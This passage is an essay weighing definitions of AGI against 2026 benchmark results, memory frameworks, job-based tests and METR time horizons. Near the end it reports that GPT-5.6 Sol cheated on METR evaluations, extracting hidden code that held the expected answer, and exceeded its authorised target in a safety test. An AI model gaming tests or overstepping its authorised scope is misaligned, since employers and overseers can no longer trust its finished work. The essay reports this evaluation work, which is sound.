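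| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 53% | 3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

In the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games. The model's notes give some idea of how it did this. It wrote down the rules of each game in a shorthand it had made up, recording which control moved which object and what to do next. This is good evidence that a language model can learn something unfamiliar within a single session.

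The benchmark does not settle whether Astra learns as efficiently as a person in Chollet's sense, because it counts only actions within a game. Chollet also takes into account the knowledge and experience a learner had beforehand, and Astra had already received an enormous amount of training. Running Astra to get the 99.9% result cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

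### What the adapted harness keeps

The two harnesses differ in what a model can remember while it plays. In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly, OpenAI found that the standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the oldest parts disappeared as well.

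OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and produced a sixth as much text. ARC Prize's adapted harness for Astra makes the same two changes.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's score in that same harness, 62.7%. The article also reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort.

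Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where it must decide for itself what to write down. Giving every model the same simple set-up also makes it easier to compare different companies' models. But a human player does not forget their reasoning after every move, so the adapted harness is a fairer test of whether Astra can learn a game as a person would. Both of Astra's scores are above OpenAI's estimate for the average tester, but that estimate is for the public games and Astra's scores are for a different set.

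ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when Astra nearly achieved one. The games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, while real life is complicated and open-ended. The foundation had drawn a firmer conclusion from low scores. "We do not yet have AGI," it wrote when it released the human results. "This dataset is the receipt." These positions are consistent, because failing a simple test of learning can show that a system lacks something general intelligence requires, even if passing does not show that it has everything required. But if low scores were good evidence against AGI, high scores must be at least some evidence for it.

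### Learning that lasts

Continual learning means gaining skill and knowledge that last, so learning a game in one session does not count. A language model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that using a chatbot does not change its weights, even if you tell it that it did a good job. What the model works out during a session is lost afterwards unless the model or its harness saves it somewhere else. According to Transformer, many researchers see the lack of continual learning as a big obstacle to general-purpose AI, and perhaps the biggest.

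The obvious solution is to keep training the model as it works. For decades, the main difficulty was that neural networks tended to lose old skills when they learned new ones. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a 2026 review of the field, argues that this problem has shrunk, because large models with a lot of prior training forget much less than small ones. It argues that cumulative learning is a bigger weakness. A mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts will pick up the next one faster, but what language models already know helps them less than we might expect.

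The review describes several ways for a model to retain what it learns. The model can write notes for itself or search records of its past work. Developers can also train it to respond without the notes as it would with them, which moves the notes' content into its weights. These methods all work to some extent, but the review leaves open whether combining them would be enough or whether something more fundamental has to change. Part of the problem is that updating a model's weights frequently, or differently for each user, is expensive.

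### Whether notes are a substitute

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes the optimistic case by comparing AI to aircraft, which fly well without flapping their wings. Perhaps AI can likewise manage without changes to its weights if it can read enough text at once and find the right notes when it needs them. But space limits this approach. *Prosaic Continual Learning* imagines a model that can read a million tokens, or small chunks of text, at once. Each task uses half of that, and the model saves 1,000 tokens of notes when it finishes. At ten tasks a day, the notes would fill the other half in 50 days. The company might have released a better model by then, but until it does, the notes give the model more information without making it more intelligent.

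Byrnes's deeper objection, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, is that a model with fixed weights can only choose among ideas already within its reach, however much text it can read. If a new subject needs concepts far beyond those, more notes will not supply them. Someone who has never studied mathematics could look up any line in a perfect set of lecture notes on quantum mechanics, but they would have to change how they think before the notes were much use. Byrnes accepts that a system that keeps updating its weights might acquire such concepts.

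Results from 2026 count against the strongest version of this objection. In February, Byrnes said in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* that language models struggle more the further they get into territory that no human has explored. Since then, they have learned unfamiliar games and helped to prove theorems that generations of mathematicians had failed to prove. Models can evidently discover a lot with fixed weights. But the games are short and models have trained heavily on mathematics, so neither result shows that notes could replace years of experience in an unfamiliar line of work.

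One reader of the interview suggested that the lasting learning could happen between models instead of within one. A million copies of a model could each work for a week, and the company could use what they learned to train the next version, much as one human generation teaches the next. Byrnes replied that the copies would make mistakes, the training would lock those mistakes in, and later versions would get worse. Another reader thought the copies could avoid this by testing their conclusions through experiments or asking people to review them. That seems likely to work where checking is quick and reliable, as it is for computer-checked proofs. Checking a restaurant manager's judgement would be much harder, because a restaurant can do badly for many reasons and the results take months to appear.

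### Most people need help too

Defenders of the majority argument can reply that hardly anyone would have general intelligence if this were the standard. Most adults could not teach themselves quantum mechanics from a textbook, and those who do learn it usually need teachers, exercises and several years. Most people's attempts at the ARC-AGI-3 games also failed, although the players only had to learn some simple rules. Byrnes's AGI could teach itself every job in the economy, which humanity has done as a whole but no individual could do.

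This is a good reply to the most demanding versions of the view, but it does not address a more modest one. Nearly everyone can start an ordinary job, learn its routines and their colleagues' habits within a few months, and still know them a year later, without anyone collecting training data for them or deciding what they should write down. Almost all adults would meet a threshold that required only this, but it is not clear that any current model would.

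## The view that general intelligence has no missing faculties

Some researchers think a system must have all the mental faculties that nearly every healthy adult has, including lasting memory, to count as generally intelligent. In their view, strength in some faculties cannot make up for lacking another. For example, if an assistant knew the law of forty countries but forgot every evening what had happened that day, learning the law of another country would not help them deal with a client who called yesterday.

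People who hold this view can accept that AI beats most adults at most written tasks. But they reject success at most tasks as the test of general intelligence, because a system could pass it while lacking a faculty that only a minority of the tasks require.

### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

The most detailed version of the view is in *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 framework by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and 31 others, including Gary Marcus. To count as AGI under this framework, a system must match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", where versatility means breadth and proficiency means how well the system does in each area.

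Hendrycks and his co-authors took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which has shaped almost all major IQ tests since around 2000. Psychologists developed the theory through factor analysis, a method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who remember lists well usually remember stories well too, both tests may depend on a broader ability. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

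The framework has ten domains worth ten points each. The table shows some of the tasks in each domain and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Examples of tasks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete; explain the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document; correct typing errors | 6 | 10 |
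| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule; plan a trip; judge what another person knows | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list; answer questions about a long film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday or a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
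| Visual processing | Rotate a shape mentally; spot an impossible event in a video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text quickly; react to a signal; draw circles with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The totals combine very uneven scores. GPT-5 averaged 97% in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 40% in the other seven domains. Its scores also varied within domains. In auditory processing, it got full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm or musical judgement. In memory retrieval, it got four of the six points for producing ideas and words quickly, but none of the four for avoiding false statements.

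Hendrycks and colleagues require a score of 100% for AGI, which they say represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a college degree. Most adults would fail. Many could not solve the calculus problems, and plenty of graduates could not give the molecular shape of sulfur tetrafluoride, which is one of the sample questions. The framework is therefore open to the objection that a fair threshold must not exclude most people. But the argument from missing faculties does not depend on such a high standard. The threshold could include only what almost every healthy adult can do, such as remembering yesterday's conversation, and GPT-5 would still fail.

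### How newer models would probably score

The website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. Results on other tests suggest which gaps have narrowed since GPT-5.

The clearest progress is in on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 lost two points on working out underlying rules and one on adapting to a rule it had to infer from feedback. *A Definition of AGI* places the ARC-AGI puzzles in this domain, and the best models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-2 and can learn the games in ARC-AGI-3. A 2026 model would probably get most of the three points GPT-5 lost.

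Visual processing has probably improved too. Hendrycks and colleagues thought poor visual reasoning limited how well agents could use computers, and GPT-6 Astra can now operate ordinary software through the screen. This evidence is indirect because a model can learn to find buttons in a spreadsheet without learning to rotate shapes mentally.

Even full marks in both domains would have raised GPT-5's total only to 66%. In early 2026, Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain. Todd also doubted that a perfect score would be enough for AGI, because some important abilities are hard to test.

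Memory storage is the hardest gap to judge because a harness can save notes for the model. The framework tests memory without external tools, so a model whose weights do not change between conversations should still score close to zero.

### How much one zero counts

*A Definition of AGI* compares a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, but its overall score is a simple average, which gives weak parts no more weight than strong ones. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system that scored 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

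Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes combining the scores differently. The proposal uses a family of averages that differ in how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the scores in *n* domains, then

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined when *p* is 0, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. When *p* is −1, the result is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores still more weight. As *p* approaches negative infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

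The next table shows the results of applying four of these rules to GPT-5's scores, the same scores but with one point out of ten for memory storage, and the scores of an imaginary system with full marks for everything except memory storage.

| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with one point for storage | Full marks except for storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 57% | 58% | 90% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% | 0% |
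| Harmonic mean | 0% | 37% | 0% |
| Weakest domain | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Under the three stricter rules, a single zero reduces the imaginary system's score from 90% to 0%. But one extra point raises GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to 49%, even though a model that remembers a tenth of what it should is not much closer to a human mind than one that remembers nothing. The stricter rules are therefore useful for revealing a gap, but they are a poor measure of progress in closing it.

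Fourati's own measure, which averages M(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, scores GPT-4 at 7% and GPT-5 at 24%. Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number so that the calculation doesn't break down, and the choice of number greatly affects the result. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but replacing its zero with 1% would give 39%, and keeping the zero would give 0%.

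Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic than the ordinary average because it is closer to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which ranged from about 10% to 18% depending on the version. The similarity now looks like a coincidence. Models have since scored over 95% on ARC-AGI-2, while a system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would get less than 40% on Fourati's measure. There was never much reason to expect the two measures to agree, since the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles do not test lasting memory.

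The choice of average doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI under the framework. No domain can score above 100%, so the ordinary average reaches 100% only when every domain does, and then all the other averages do too. The framework's definition therefore already rules out missing faculties. The dispute over averages is about how far a system is from the 100% threshold, or whether a lower threshold would be reasonable.

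### Whether every faculty is a bottleneck

Multiplying scores makes sense when a task needs several faculties at once. If a task needs four faculties and each works independently 90% of the time, the chance of success is 0.9 to the power of 4, or about 66%. If one of the four never works, the chance is zero, however good the others are.

But few tasks need all ten of the framework's abilities. Claude could help prove the Riemann hypothesis without any sense of rhythm. Suppose 30% of mental tasks require remembering earlier days, and a system has no such memory and no way to work around that, but does everything else perfectly. It can still do 70% of the tasks, so a score of zero would describe it poorly.

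Fourati's main reply is that human abilities depend on one another, so people with an extreme weakness in one area tend to be impaired more widely. The same need not be true of AI. A person could never learn mathematics without lasting memory, but GPT-5 has none and still got full marks in the subject because it had acquired the ability in training. How serious a gap is for AI depends on how many tasks it affects and how well the system can work around it. By this standard, a lack of lasting memory is far more serious than a lack of musical judgement.

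### Flawed questions and arbitrary weights

Critics also doubt the scores themselves. A reader commenting on *A Definition of AGI* gave DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, some of the paper's sample questions for testing vision. Answering from memory and using only clues in the wording, DeepSeek got one question right in two of three attempts, so a model that cannot see might score quite well. The reader also estimated that about 30% of the problems came from American school exams from around 2014, which were almost certainly in the models' training data.

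Hendrycks and colleagues reply to both complaints. They say their examples only illustrate the tasks, so answering them correctly is not enough to show that a system has the ability. They recommend rewording questions or using new ones, in case a company has trained its model on the originals. This defence is sensible, but it leaves much to the grader's judgement, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may arrive at different totals. In any case, leaked and badly designed questions mostly make AI look better than it is, so they are a reason to doubt the points GPT-5 received rather than the points it lost.

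The weights are harder to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of the ten domains 10% to reward breadth, and they say other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 would have scored 74% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together counted for 60% of the total, and 46% if they counted for 10%. But it had full marks in only two domains, so it could have reached 100% only if the other eight counted for nothing.

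Speed seems out of place among the framework's domains, because a system that takes a minute to find a letter on a page is slow but does not lack a faculty. Some of the tasks may also be too easy to reveal a gap. GPT-5 got full marks for understanding what other people know and believe, which the framework tests with short stories. Yet in March 2026, Google DeepMind judged that leading models were worse than most people at reading social situations. A model can correctly answer that a shopper is unaware of mouldy crisps in a sealed tin and still fail to recognise that a colleague is offended.

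### Judging a machine by human faculties

A deeper objection is that a list of human abilities is the wrong way to judge a machine. General intelligence might be possible without the faculties people have, or with the work divided differently among a system's parts. For example, an AI might consist of several programs that together reason and remember as well as a person, though none is intelligent alone. Testing only one of them would make the AI look far less capable than it is.

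The clearest case is the framework's treatment of memory, where Hendrycks and colleagues describe saved notes, very long inputs and web searches as "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness elsewhere. Critics ask why the term doesn't also cover step-by-step written reasoning, in which a model uses its skill with language to make up for weak logic. GPT-5 was allowed to reason this way in the tests. People use workarounds too, and few would say that a manager who relies on a diary lacks intelligence.

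*A Definition of AGI* gives two reasons for not counting such workarounds. The first is that they use a lot of computing power and eventually fail on work that builds up over days or weeks. A test lasting several weeks could check this prediction. The second is that searching a database is no substitute for a memory that is part of the mind. This reason is weaker because it concerns how the system works inside, and a user who needs an assistant to remember last month's decisions has no reason to care where the memories are stored. It would be fairer to test memory with whatever software the system normally uses, and to make the tests long enough to show whether the workarounds keep working.

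The usual defence of the list is that people are the only example of general intelligence we have. That makes human abilities a reasonable starting point, but factor analysis may be a poor guide to which ones are essential, because it finds abilities by looking at how people's scores differ. It would not detect something that every healthy adult could do equally well. The argument from missing faculties is about the things everyone can do, so the list could leave out some of the most important ones.

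### Levels of performance and breadth

In the 2023 paper "Levels of AGI", Shane Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers took a more gradual approach. According to Todd, they rated systems separately on how many tasks they can do and how well they do them. Deep Blue was narrow but strong, while an early language model such as GPT-2 was more general but weak.

A general system's level depends on how it compares with people who have the relevant skill. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "expert" AGI at least as well as the 90th percentile. A system that outperforms everyone is superintelligent. The comparison must cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones, which involve thinking about one's own thinking, such as planning and judging how well one has done.

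Competent AGI is a much higher bar than it sounds, because a system would have to match a typical translator at translation, a typical accountant at accounting and a typical programmer at programming. No single person could do this across a wide range of professions. But a wide range need not include everything, so a system with a missing faculty might qualify if it could still do enough. The definition that Todd attributes to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a similar allowance by requiring AI to be at least as good as people at *nearly* all cognitive tasks.

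The 2025 revision of "Levels of AGI" still rated the best systems as "emerging", the level below competent. Todd agreed in early 2026, partly because leading models could not finish a children's Pokémon game that takes several days to play. Models have since improved and probably match the median skilled adult at many more tasks. But neither scale defines exactly how wide a range of tasks is enough, so neither shows whether the remaining gaps still matter.

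### Hassabis and the Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, according to 澎湃新闻's report on his forecasts, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). 程 (2026) reports in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* that he is unimpressed by high scores on fixed benchmarks, which he sees as a sign of improvement at narrow tasks.

In January 2026, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that continual learning "has not been cracked yet", and that AI also needed better memory and more efficient use of the text it can read at once (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, 2026). When DeepMind launched an institute in September to help society prepare for AGI, the institute's directors said that AI still lacked consistency and creativity (*Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion*, 2026).

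He nevertheless expects AGI soon. In April he thought it very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five. In October he told Ben Cohen of The Wall Street Journal that it would take two to three years, which would mean late 2028 to late 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. Kanchwala notes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that other outlets give different figures for Hassabis's earlier forecasts, so it is unclear how much he has changed his mind. All of his estimates imply that AGI has not arrived yet.

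Hassabis has also proposed what he calls the Einstein test. Developers would train a system only on what people knew before a certain date and see whether it could make Einstein's discoveries by itself. Reports differ on the cut-off date and the task. In Kanchwala's version, the system has knowledge up to 1911 and must derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026), the cut-off is 1901 and the system must reproduce Einstein's 1905 papers, including those on special relativity and the photoelectric effect. With the 1911 cut-off, the system can build on special relativity but must derive a harder theory.

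A model trained on modern text has read Einstein's work many times, so its ability to explain relativity proves little. In this test, the model would never have seen that work and would have to make the discovery itself. It would also have to decide, as Einstein did, which assumptions about space and time to give up. The mathematical proofs of 2026 required no such choice, because the Riemann hypothesis was already a precisely stated problem that people recognised as important. But far less text survives from before 1901 than developers use to train a modern model, so if the system failed, we would not know whether it lacked originality or had too little to learn from.

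The Einstein test is far too demanding as a threshold for AGI, because almost no physicist alive in 1901 could have passed it, and those physicists had general intelligence. It also has little to do with missing faculties, since a system might derive relativity and still forget yesterday's conversation. Hassabis could reply that the human mind is capable of such discoveries, so a system that can do everything the mind can should be capable of them too. But this compares AI with the most exceptional humans instead of the ordinary adult. It is more reasonable to treat the test as evidence of one ability, originality, than as a requirement for general intelligence.

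Other researchers at his company seem to set the bar lower. Minute Mirror's *After AGI, What Comes Next?* describes a paper in which DeepMind researchers take AGI to mean doing most cognitive tasks about as well as an average person. In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind institute, Genewein (2026) treats general intelligence as a continuum. The essay discusses four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models and more data, new technical approaches, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself. On a continuum like this, a system could reach AGI well before it passes the Einstein test.

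### People who lack a faculty

Some people lack a faculty that most others have, and they are no less generally intelligent for it. This is a serious problem for the view that a single missing faculty rules out general intelligence. A blind person taking the tests in *A Definition of AGI* would lose all ten points for visual processing and four more for visual working memory. With full marks for everything else, they would score 86%, and the geometric mean of their scores would be zero.

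A defender could reply that the threshold applies only to machines. That avoids the insulting conclusion that blind people lack general intelligence. But if a person can have general intelligence without sight, then sight is not necessary for it, and we need some other reason to require sight of a machine.

A better reply is to distinguish a faculty of the mind from the sense that supplies it with information. Blind people can think about space without sight. They can learn the layout of a city and reason about the shapes of objects they have touched. *A Definition of AGI* relies on a similar distinction when it leaves out touch and movement, because it aims to measure the mind rather than its sensors. Applying the distinction consistently would mean dropping the requirement to process images and sounds, and testing spatial reasoning in whatever form suits the system. This would make the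 threshold fairer to blind and deaf people and easier for AI to meet.

This reply does not work for severe amnesia, which Korsakoff's syndrome can cause, because amnesia affects the mind itself. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system with 90% overall and no memory storage "functionally impaired". We might describe a person with the syndrome that way too, without denying that they have general intelligence.

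Defenders can still argue that GPT-5 had too many gaps. It had no lasting memory, scored zero on visual reasoning and could not reliably avoid inventing facts, a combination that hardly anyone has. This argument is more plausible than the original, but defenders who make it must give up the claim that a single gap is always disqualifying and decide how many serious gaps are too many. Newer models have also probably closed some of GPT-5's gaps.

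## The view that general intelligence must be able to do people's jobs

The number of faculties an AI system lacks does not show how much each one matters. Employers often learn how much a person's weaknesses matter only by hiring them, and some researchers would likewise judge AI by putting it to work. According to *Beyond the Turing Test*, from Am I Stronger Yet?, the key question about AI is now whether it can hold down a job, rather than whether it can think.

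Using jobs as the standard also partly solves the problem of which tasks to count. If someone pays for a task, it matters to at least one person, and the wage roughly shows how much. But people also use their minds for many things they aren't paid to do, such as raising a child or settling a quarrel with a friend.

### Three ways to make work the test

The best-known version of this view is in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI published the charter in April 2018, and The Next Web covered it in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). The company's newer principles put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but people still use the charter's definition.

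The definition does not specify how to count work. Suppose an economy has ten equally valuable jobs, each made up of ten equally valuable tasks, and AI outperforms people at eight of the tasks in every job. AI then leads at 80% of the work if we count tasks, but at none of it if we count whole jobs, because a person still has to do the other two tasks. The word "autonomous" is a reason to count jobs, since a system that needs a person for part of every job is not working on its own. Todd reads the definition this way, as requiring that employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, and judged in early 2026 that AI clearly did not meet this standard. "Almost any" is stricter than the charter's "most", but AI would also have failed if the standard were most jobs.

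Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in 2005 to replace the Turing test. At first he required AI programs to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the AI safety institute MIRI, notes that he then required only that they be able to automate those jobs, partly because many jobs will disappear anyway. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner, so a system that could only use a computer would not fully pass. It could still get partial credit because, as the Foresight Institute explains, Nilsson wanted to measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably.

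*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes Nilsson's argument for "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate program for each job. This condition matters because companies could automate many jobs one at a time without building anything general. For example, Google got its early driverless car to work partly by mapping almost every road in the country in great detail, which would not help the car learn another job.

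A more recent proposal, the "Turing-AGI Test" in Ng's *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), would be easier to run. The subject, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Developers don't know the job in advance, so they cannot prepare a model for it as they can for a published benchmark.

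Ng does not specify how many jobs an AI would have to try, and success at a single call centre would be weak evidence of generality. Comparing the AI with a skilled operator may also be too strict, because a skilled operator has far more practice than anyone can get in a few days of training. It would be fairer to compare it with capable people who are new to the job.

### What a job adds to its written tasks

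Exam questions state what is being asked, but almost any job involves finding out what someone wants. Models have improved at this. Huxiu describes a demonstration in which OpenAI asked two models to build a job-search website for somebody changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking anything. GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person wanted to enter. OpenAI chose the example, but asking was clearly the better decision, since a website for the wrong industry would be useless.

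Jobs also go on for months or years, and what an employee should do in March may depend on what happened in January. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, considers whether AI could get around this by dividing up the work. Cotra notes that an hour of debugging is nearly impossible to split among several people, while a month-long software project splits fairly easily. If long projects are collections of shorter ones, AIs that could dependably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size, with some managing the others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people do better when they understand the whole project, and dividing up six months of work cleanly enough might take two months.

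Jobs also involve dealing with other people, who may be confused, impatient or dishonest. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in real businesses, put an AI-run vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The AI gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*.

Workers are also responsible for their mistakes. Part of this responsibility is legal, and a system is not less intelligent because it cannot sign a contract or pay damages. But responsibility also requires the ability to notice, admit and correct errors. An employer must be able to trust that finished work is what it appears to be. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained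 the expected answer. Astra seems to behave better. OpenAI reports that in a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

### How AI does at professional work

The most recent test used real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on these tasks and found that none met Epoch's standard for its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. This is good evidence that leading models cannot yet replace Epoch's staff. But Epoch hires specialists, and most people would probably fall short of its standard too.

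METR found a similar weakness in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research, including some tasks that depended on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Work like choosing a research direction is hard to train for, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was right.

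Some users are more impressed. Latent.Space (2026), a newsletter for AI engineers, had early access to Astra and concluded that it was a fully capable AI engineer, available for less than $6 an hour. It reported that Astra could choose and train models, label data, and deploy and debug entire systems. This is an informal judgement about one occupation, and much of that occupation is checkable work, which models do best. It is still relevant to Nilsson's test, because engineering is one of the jobs that count.

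AI models are improving steadily on tests of computer use. In OpenAI's simulations of OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored 72.6%, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 65.7%, and cut the average time per task from about 75 minutes to about 40. An office worker who failed at more than a quarter of such tasks would still need a lot of supervision. Astra scored even lower on AutomationBench, at 41.4%.

OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, is closer to a direct test of the charter's definition. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks, such as writing legal briefs and producing engineering designs, from 44 occupations. Other experts then compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, and OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 three months later. But EconoTimes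 (2026) points out that OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra, the model that prompted the September declarations.

Even a perfect score would not show that AI could do the 44 jobs, because each task comes with its instructions and files, and the AI doesn't have to deal with a client. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released a month after GDPval, used whole freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and game development. Half of its 240 projects had taken a human professional more than 11 hours. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's, and the best agent succeeded at only 2.5% of the projects. That figure is too old to describe current agents, but it shows how much the choice of test can matter, since AI matched professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks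 at about the same time.

### A shop with an AI manager

Running a business involves many things that tests leave out. In little more than a year, Andon Labs went from a vending machine in Anthropic's office to AI-run shops and cafes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The best known is Andon Market in San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, obtained the permits, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, and told it to make a profit.

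Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, SFist (2026) reports, and got the shop ready for its opening day but forgot to schedule any staff. It also ordered too many candles, misprinted some mugs and spent $700 on prints of its own art. Huxiu adds that it fell behind with the rent and approved requests for time off without considering the consequences. An early report put the loss at around $13,000. After four months, the shop was down $62,000, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*

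Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that Luna could do each task individually, such as buying stock, setting prices and finding people to run the shop, but that something more strategic might be missing. If he is right, Luna is a good example of a system that can do most of a job's tasks but not the job as a whole.

The loss alone is weaker evidence than it looks. New shops often lose money, and Andon Labs' founders did not expect this one to be lucrative. Four months' rent was $30,000, which would be nearly half of the loss if that figure includes rent. There was no similar human-managed shop to compare it with, and many people with $100,000 and no retail experience would also have lost money. Sonnet 4.6 is also well behind the best models of late 2026. The forgotten staff schedule is stronger evidence than the loss, because hardly any human manager would open a shop without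 arranging for someone to work there.

### How METR measures the length of a task

METR compares AI with skilled workers by measuring the length of the tasks an AI can complete. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as quickly as possible. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times.

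METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the results become a time horizon. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. Leaving out some technical details, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

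A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can do by how long they take people. It does not measure how long an AI can work without help, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people. METR also warns that an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI could do a day of any employee's work. The people it times are new to each task, so they resemble a recent hire more than an experienced employee. The tasks come mostly from software and have clear goals that a computer can check, and agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

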